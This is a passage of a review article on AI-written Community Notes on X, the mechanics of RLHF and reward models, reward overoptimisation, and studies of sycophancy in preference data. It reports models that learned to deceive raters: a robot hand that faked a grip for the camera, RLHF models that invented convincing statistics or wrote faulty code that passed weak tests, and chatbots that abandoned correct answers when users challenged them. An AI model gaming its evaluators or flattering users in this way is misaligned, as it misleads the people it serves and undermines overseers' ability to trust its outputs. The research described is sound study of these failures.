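X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Software can propose notes, but only human contributors rate them. R Street counted 31,464 AI-written notes by March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. By June, the Community Writer, a system run by X's own team, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones. Miller and colleagues, who built it, report that the daily number of visible notes had risen 86% by September 2026, and that 42% of posts with a visible note have notes only from AI.

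The evidence on whether AI notes do better with raters depends on the comparison:

| | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: one AI writer and humans, on posts the AI chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Their writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human notes usually came first and collected about twice as many ratings. Having fewer ratings can lower a note's score, because the formula applies a fixed penalty that pulls the score towards zero unless there are enough ratings to outweigh the penalty. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI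 notes scored higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. R Street's comparison mixes notes on different posts, and AI writers can avoid subjects on which notes rarely succeed.

In one version of Li and Bakker's analysis, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

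These figures all measure approval by raters rather than accuracy, and the Community Writer optimises for that approval. X trained one of its models on what contributors had previously found helpful. A second model predicts which posts are likely to get a visible note, and others reject drafts that raters would probably turn down. After a note goes up for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings. X also lets AI writers submit up to 500 notes a day if their success rate is high enough, compared with 50 a day for those with half the rate needed for 500.

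These measures save volunteers' time, since the Community Writer uses only 22% of all ratings. They also discourage notes on the most divisive claims, because an accurate note that one camp will reject counts against the writer just as a useless one does. A model that learns which corrections people like may also learn a persuasive style along with careful research. Goodhart's law applies here as it does to clicks, although it is harder to win approval for a misleading note from opposing camps than from one.

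*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a more basic problem. DiResta's bot looks for evidence about election rumours, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so it often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker has published the same information. When a rumour is new, somebody has to find out what happened before software can summarise it.

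### Agreement and truth

DiResta also describes a false claim that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. An influencer had posted screenshots of changing vote totals on the Associated Press website, taken while the agency was updating its count. The agency, the governor of California and law enforcement disputed the allegation, and fact-checkers explained the error. Both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none passed.

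The simple version of the formula used above shows how this can happen. Suppose 95% of left-wing raters and 20% of right-wing raters approve of an accurate note about an election. Its score is the average, 0.575, minus 0.2, or 0.375, so it stays hidden. Then suppose a note about an unfamiliar chemical is wrong but sounds sensible, and 65% of each camp approves. Its score is 0.45 and everyone sees it, because the formula can remove bias that divides the camps but not a mistake they share.

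Agreement between opposing camps is good evidence when members of each camp can check the claim and want to prove the other side wrong. A link helps because a sceptical rater can open it. Agreement is weaker evidence when nobody has the knowledge to judge, and disagreement is little evidence against a correction when one camp has a strong reason to reject it even if it is true. The diversified feed on Bluesky avoided this problem only because it was not designed to assess truth.

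Google's raters have nearly the opposite weakness. They defer to reputation and consensus, so they can mark down a page that claims an election was rigged when official results and reliable reporting contradict it, whatever either party thinks. But they may also mark down an outsider who is right, and people who distrust the institutions the raters rely on will distrust the ratings too. On a technical question, neither a generalist rater nor a balanced crowd can replace someone who can check the answer, such as a physician grading an AI's medical advice.

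## InstructGPT: human comparisons as a training signal

Google's raters and X's contributors judge pages and notes that already exist, whereas AI developers use people's judgements to change what a chatbot will write. OpenAI built InstructGPT and then ChatGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model using *preference data*, records of which answers people judged better. RLHF improved accuracy on tasks where the raters could see mistakes. On harder tasks, researchers have produced models whose answers people approve of more often but which are not correct more often.

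### From backflips to summaries

The method started with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train software on tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily demonstrate or define it. They showed a person two clips of the software's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the software was trained to behave in ways that the program predicted people would prefer. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

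Two problems arose that still matter. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor had no judgements of the behaviour that appeared later in training. In the tennis-like game Pong, it misjudged what people wanted, and the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated endlessly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a robot hand that learned to fool evaluators instead of picking an object up. It stopped in the camera's line of sight to the object, and from that angle it seemed to have a grip on it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped evaluators to judge depth.

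Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Labellers in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this team gave its labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

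Labellers also rated summaries from the models trained on comparisons as more accurate, although coverage improved most. They preferred these summaries partly because they were longer, and adjusting for length lowered the preference by about five points. Still, a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words) is easy to check against the post.

### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next word of internet text and often failed to do what users asked.

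OpenAI first had about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, write good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts and produced the starting model for the rest of the training.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI asked them to consider truthfulness and possible harm, but to put helpfulness first when these conflicted. For the final evaluation, it put truthfulness and avoiding harm first. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

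Next, OpenAI trained a reward model to give each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts scores into predicted choices. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that labellers will split evenly between them. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the model predicts that 73% of labellers will prefer A. With a difference of two points the prediction is 88%, and with three points it is 95%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good by any absolute standard.

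Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average of this quantity over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

Here *r* is the score, *x* the prompt, *y*⁺ the answer the labeller preferred and *y*⁻ the one they rejected. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scored one point more than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored one point less.

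If 73 of 100 labellers prefer A, the loss is lowest when A scores about one point higher than B. This is true whether the 73 spotted an error in B or all missed the same error in A.

In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise the average of

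*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and λ sets its strength. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3λ points. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model has seen human judgements. InstructGPT's full objective also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, because RLHF had made it worse at some standard tests of translation and reading comprehension.

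The strength of the penalty determines how far the training exaggerates a preference. Without the term for ordinary text, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*/λ). Suppose there are only two answers, the starting model gives A 10% of the time, and A scores one point more because 73% of labellers prefer it:

| Penalty strength, λ | How often the trained model gives A |
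|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

When 73% of labellers prefer one kind of response and the penalty is weak, the model writes that kind almost every time, and the other 27% of labellers have almost no influence.

### More approval and more accuracy

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was also given examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

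InstructGPT was also more accurate. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test mostly of questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although Ouyang and colleagues elsewhere call the improvement small. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was an exception. It was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred it to a much larger model, so at that scale higher approval already did not mean greater truthfulness.

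These comparisons do not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the example answers. But the fall in invented details occurred on tasks where labellers had the source text, which is where their approval should match accuracy most closely.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in the same way, with trainers writing both sides of example conversations and ranking alternative replies. When it launched the chatbot that November, it warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why such errors were hard to fix. The reinforcement-learning stage had no source of truth, though automatic checks now provide one for some subjects. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Trainers also wrote the example answers from their own knowledge, which could include facts missing from the model's earlier training. Imitating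 those answers may teach the model to make claims that its training does not support.

Companies still rely on such comparisons, as Meta does for its AI characters.

### Optimising too hard

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers with different drift penalties and asked people to judge their summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the ones the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall using a large reward model in place of human raters. The summarisation result shows that it also occurs when people do the judging.

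Reinforcement learning produced a different curve from choosing the best of *n* answers. The true score followed *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* again measures drift and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains disappear at *d* = e^(α/β). The peak therefore comes at about 37% of the distance at which the gains disappear, compared with half for the best of *n*.

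Adding a drift penalty did not raise the peak true score. At any given amount of drift, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reward models with more parameters did raise the peak, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

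Fresh comparisons should also help, as they did in Pong. If training covers the same total drift in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a final score higher by β*d* log *k*. This assumes the constants stay the same in every round, which the team did not test.

Some developers have since dropped the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on the comparisons, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall, using GPT-4 instead of people to choose between answers. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse. It is still unclear how the damage depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for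 this, and describes accurate laws as an eventual goal.

### Length and confidence

Reward models learn from comparisons that longer answers usually win. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, so it favoured length more than its labellers did. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because those answers looked more comprehensive.

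Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's success came from length. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the rise in reward remained. They also trained models with a reward that depended on nothing but length, and had language models simulate human judges:

| Preference data | Rise in reward due to length | Wins against starting model, learned reward | Wins against starting model, length-only reward |
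|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between answers to general questions | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on technical answers | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| Machine-generated conversations | 73% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on an answer's length did about as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. The simulated judges may favour length, which would inflate both win rates. However, length cannot be the whole explanation. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to produce longer answers. A more descriptive answer may be more complete, but it also contains more claims for a rater to check.

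Confidence affects judgements of accuracy more directly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer assertively or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers who marked errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully. The crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Training on such ratings would teach a model to sound confident, which harms calibration even if its facts don't change.

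Hosking and colleagues also found that factual errors had a fairly small effect on overall ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, and errors lowered them much less. Their crowdworkers had less training than OpenAI's labellers, so the bias may be weaker in a carefully run project. Raters may also favour answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

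A long, confident answer can still be correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could raise approval without improving correctness, using two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. The researchers paid participants more for correct decisions and did not tell them which answers came from the trained model.

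The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Because the students in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

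Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

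The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After the model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, readers misjudged more than half of its answers to these questions.

The starting model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. The trained model argued consistently and invented convincing evidence, such as statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so students had to rely on tests, and some of these programs passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the rater even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program passed 58% and did not fool the rater. Training can produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score.

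The raters put in as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

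The time limit is the main reason to doubt that the figures apply elsewhere. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. The programming result is really about weak tests, although the tests matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and current models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these. But on harder tasks, a rater with ten minutes may also have too little time, as those readers did.

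### Raters who miss a swapped choice

RLHF also assumes that a rater's choice reflects a reasonably stable opinion. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then handed some of them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap, an effect known as choice blindness.

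Wu asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one the worker had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One worker had preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. Wu then showed them the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

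That participant was not typical, since only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had actually chosen, which suggests they remembered it without noticing the swap, and 35.5% were too vague to classify. Some people may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object, since 40% showed some awareness of it during or after the task.

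Wu's experiment shows that people can defend an answer they rejected a moment earlier, so a written justification is weak evidence that a rater had good reasons. Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but this figure is not an error rate for preference data. Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary labelling project would have stored the original choice correctly.

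Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points, a change that developers could easily overlook. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information about preference, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The scores of the picked answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased, and the scores partly tracked answer length.

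Replacing human raters with language models did not solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected, and nine almost always objected. But some seemed to be checking the claim against their earlier explanation rather than their judgement. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its explanation was still in the conversation, and 52% of the time when it had answered with only a letter.

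The comparisons that Wu did not change provide the most direct evidence about the labels themselves. The pairs came from a public preference dataset released by Anthropic, and participants agreed with its existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's screened labellers had agreed with one another 73% of the time, though on different answers.

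## Preference datasets: how far human votes teach sycophancy

If people prefer answers that agree with them, a chatbot trained on their choices may learn *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users when it should correct them or qualify what they say. Trained chatbots clearly do this, but researchers disagree about how much human votes cause it. Work from Anthropic, Harvard and Boston University points to a bias towards agreement in what raters prefer. A later study from Meta found that raters' preference for agreement is weak on average and often justified.

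### What 15,000 choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, often after a correct answer. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower accuracy by as much as 27%. These chatbots are long out of date, but their developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers then examined what such feedback rewards.

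They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

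Here σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how strongly that feature affects the choice, and the fitting method kept it near zero unless the data supported a larger value. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

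With other features equal, crowdworkers were more likely to choose the answer that better matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. The effects were modest, with no feature changing an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, but the two preferences conflict when the user's belief is false.

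This analysis has two weaknesses. GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so where it missed an error, the analysis could not fully separate agreement from accuracy. The feature also counted every match with the user's beliefs, including correct ones.

For each of 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The agreeing answers were unusually strong because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers could not look anything up but still tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

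However, the researchers ranked difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true, so the hardest group will tend to contain claims that are debatable rather than false. It includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking.

Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model's scores had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, the chatbot became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

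### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising for a reward increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, and let *r* be the answer's reward. The optimisation strength β is the inverse of the drift penalty λ that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. If training finds the best possible model, it changes the probability of agreement by

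Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / E[e^(β*r*)]

E is the average and Cov the covariance over the answers the starting model would give to that prompt. Training therefore raises agreement with a false claim exactly when Cov is positive, that is, when agreeing answers tend to have higher reward, measured as e^(β*r*).

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. If corrections have a reward of 0, then at strength 1 each correction has a weight of 1 and each agreeing answer a weight of e^0.5 = 1.65. The average weight is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.65 = 1.195, and the covariance between agreement and weight is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) = 0.136. Agreement rises by 0.136/1.195, or 11 percentage points, to 41%. At strength 4, each agreeing answer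 has a weight of 7.39, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

| Agreement before training | Extra reward for agreeing | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | 41% | 76% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 21% | 5% |
| 1% | +0.5 | 2% | 7% |

The last row shows why a model that reliably gives the correct answer is fairly safe. It produces so few agreeing answers that even rewarding agreement has little effect.

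For weak optimisation there is a simpler approximation. If *p* is the starting rate of agreement, the change is about

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

In the first row at strength 1, this gives 0.21 × 0.5, or 10.5 points, close to the exact figure. Whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

Under strong optimisation, the type of answer with the higher average score can become less common, because the exponential weights the highest-scoring answers so heavily. Suppose that answers agreeing with the user all score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at strength 1 the share of answers that agree rises from 30% to 37%. At strength 4 that share falls to 0.3%, because the few high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight.

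Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the votes. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly and there are unlimited comparisons, the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for correcting ones equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and changes steeply near 0% and 100%. Agreement can therefore win most votes and still earn a lower mean reward. If nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. Its average log-odds is still −0.09, so light training on these votes would make the model agree slightly less.

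### Testing the reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons score agreement above factual accuracy. They took factual questions and added either a user's tentative wrong guess or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with the reward models. The factual answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

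The researchers then had another chatbot answer the same prompts several times and kept the answer with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common where the average reward favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction, as the theory predicted. This chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, although this comparison involved only one pair of models.

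The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the chatbot either to support the user or to put accuracy first, which probably changed its tone as well as its conclusions. They did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have scored some answers higher for their encouraging tone rather than for agreeing with the user. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and AI companies often use much larger ones.

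Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

*c* = max(0, (1/β) log(*m*₁/*m*₀))

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average among the others. In the example, *c* is 0.5 at either strength, which cancels the bonus for agreeing and leaves the model at 30%. They prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF.

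They did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty also does nothing about the original 30%. The main practical difficulty is that the developer needs software that can detect when a user is wrong. With such software for every subject, the developer could reward accuracy directly. Penalising all agreement would avoid the need for this software, but it would teach the chatbot to contradict users who are right.

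### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A preference for agreeable answers may be harmless or even useful when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate agreement that is warranted from agreement that is not. They used a language model to grade how well the evidence supports each claim a user makes, and then to rate the answer's response to that claim from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader flags "inappropriate agreement" when an answer fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction.

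Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to HH-RLHF, to votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Overall gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
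|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall gap came from agreement with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user without good reason. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, it was more common in preferred answers by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data does not support the simple claim that human votes teach chatbots to flatter.

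The main exception is invalid moral claims, which include one-sided accounts of other people's behaviour. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured validation of these claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. This may be partly because people on Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that training on votes from the person who wrote the prompt would produce more sycophancy, because that person shares the misconception in it. The contrast fits their conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their topics, countries, instructions and answers. The user's attitude matters too, as the gap was −3.5 points when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism.

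Community Alignment also had the problem to some extent. Among its American annotators, preferred answers were 10.1 points more agreeable to invalid factual claims, though this figure rests on only 375 comparisons. Three members of the Meta team, Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, also helped create Community Alignment, so an independent comparison of the three datasets would be useful.

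The smaller differences are less reliable because the grading was automated. On a separate set of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority view of three team members 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. When three language models graded the same answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, their consistency in flagging inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One flagged 30.6% of answers and another 42.1%. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size, though they could all have missed the same false claims.

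### Rubrics and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined two possible causes of sycophancy that involve no human votes. One is the *rubric*, the written list of criteria that a developer gives an LLM judge for scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The team chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote rubrics for these values from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge was to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

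For each value, the team trained two copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and those trained with the opposite rubrics 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%. The gap was consistent across all 20 values. It had grown steadily, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it further.

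The difference is still small, given that some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded agreement while their opposites rewarded correction. The team had also picked values likely to cause problems. With 20 values drawn at random, some of the emphasised rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A rubric for "intellectual objectivity", for example, reduced it by rewarding the correction of errors. Replacing human raters with an LLM judge therefore removes the raters' bias but not necessarily the reward for agreement, which a developer can write into the rubric by accident.

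The other cause is personalisation, which acts after training. Many chatbots receive a summary of stored information about the user with each question. The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages to tempt chatbots into agreeing with an invented person, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Putting the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

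A profile of someone else had little effect, which suggests that the models responded to the match between profile and message rather than to the extra text. Inserting a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding between the matching profile and the message reduced the total increase to 2.42 points. Without any profile, a long conversation full of personal details raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the details were about someone else.

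These figures probably overstate the effect in everyday use, because the invented people have clearer opinions than real users and the team wrote the messages to suit these profiles. None of the messages contained a valid claim, so the test cannot show whether a profile also makes models agree more with users who are right. The test also does not rule out human votes as an underlying cause, since models may have learned in training to adapt their answers to whatever they know about a user.

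### Small gaps and strong training

The Meta study's gaps look small mainly because most comparisons were ties. Shapira and colleagues' analysis shows that the direct effect of votes depends on pairs in which one answer agrees with a false claim and the other corrects it. The closest match in the Meta data is the set of pairs in which only one answer agrees inappropriately. Dividing the published figures by the number of such pairs gives a rough idea of what training could do with them:

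| Dataset | Pairs in which only one answer agrees inappropriately | How often raters preferred that answer | Implied extra reward | Approximate agreement at strength 4, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 15% | 58% | 0.32 | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20% | 55% | 0.21 | 50% |
| Community Alignment | 13% | 50% | 0.02 | 31% |

The rate of agreement with false claims can therefore double while the gap across all comparisons is about two points. The 55% and 58% are also close to the six-point effect that Sharma and colleagues found by a different method.

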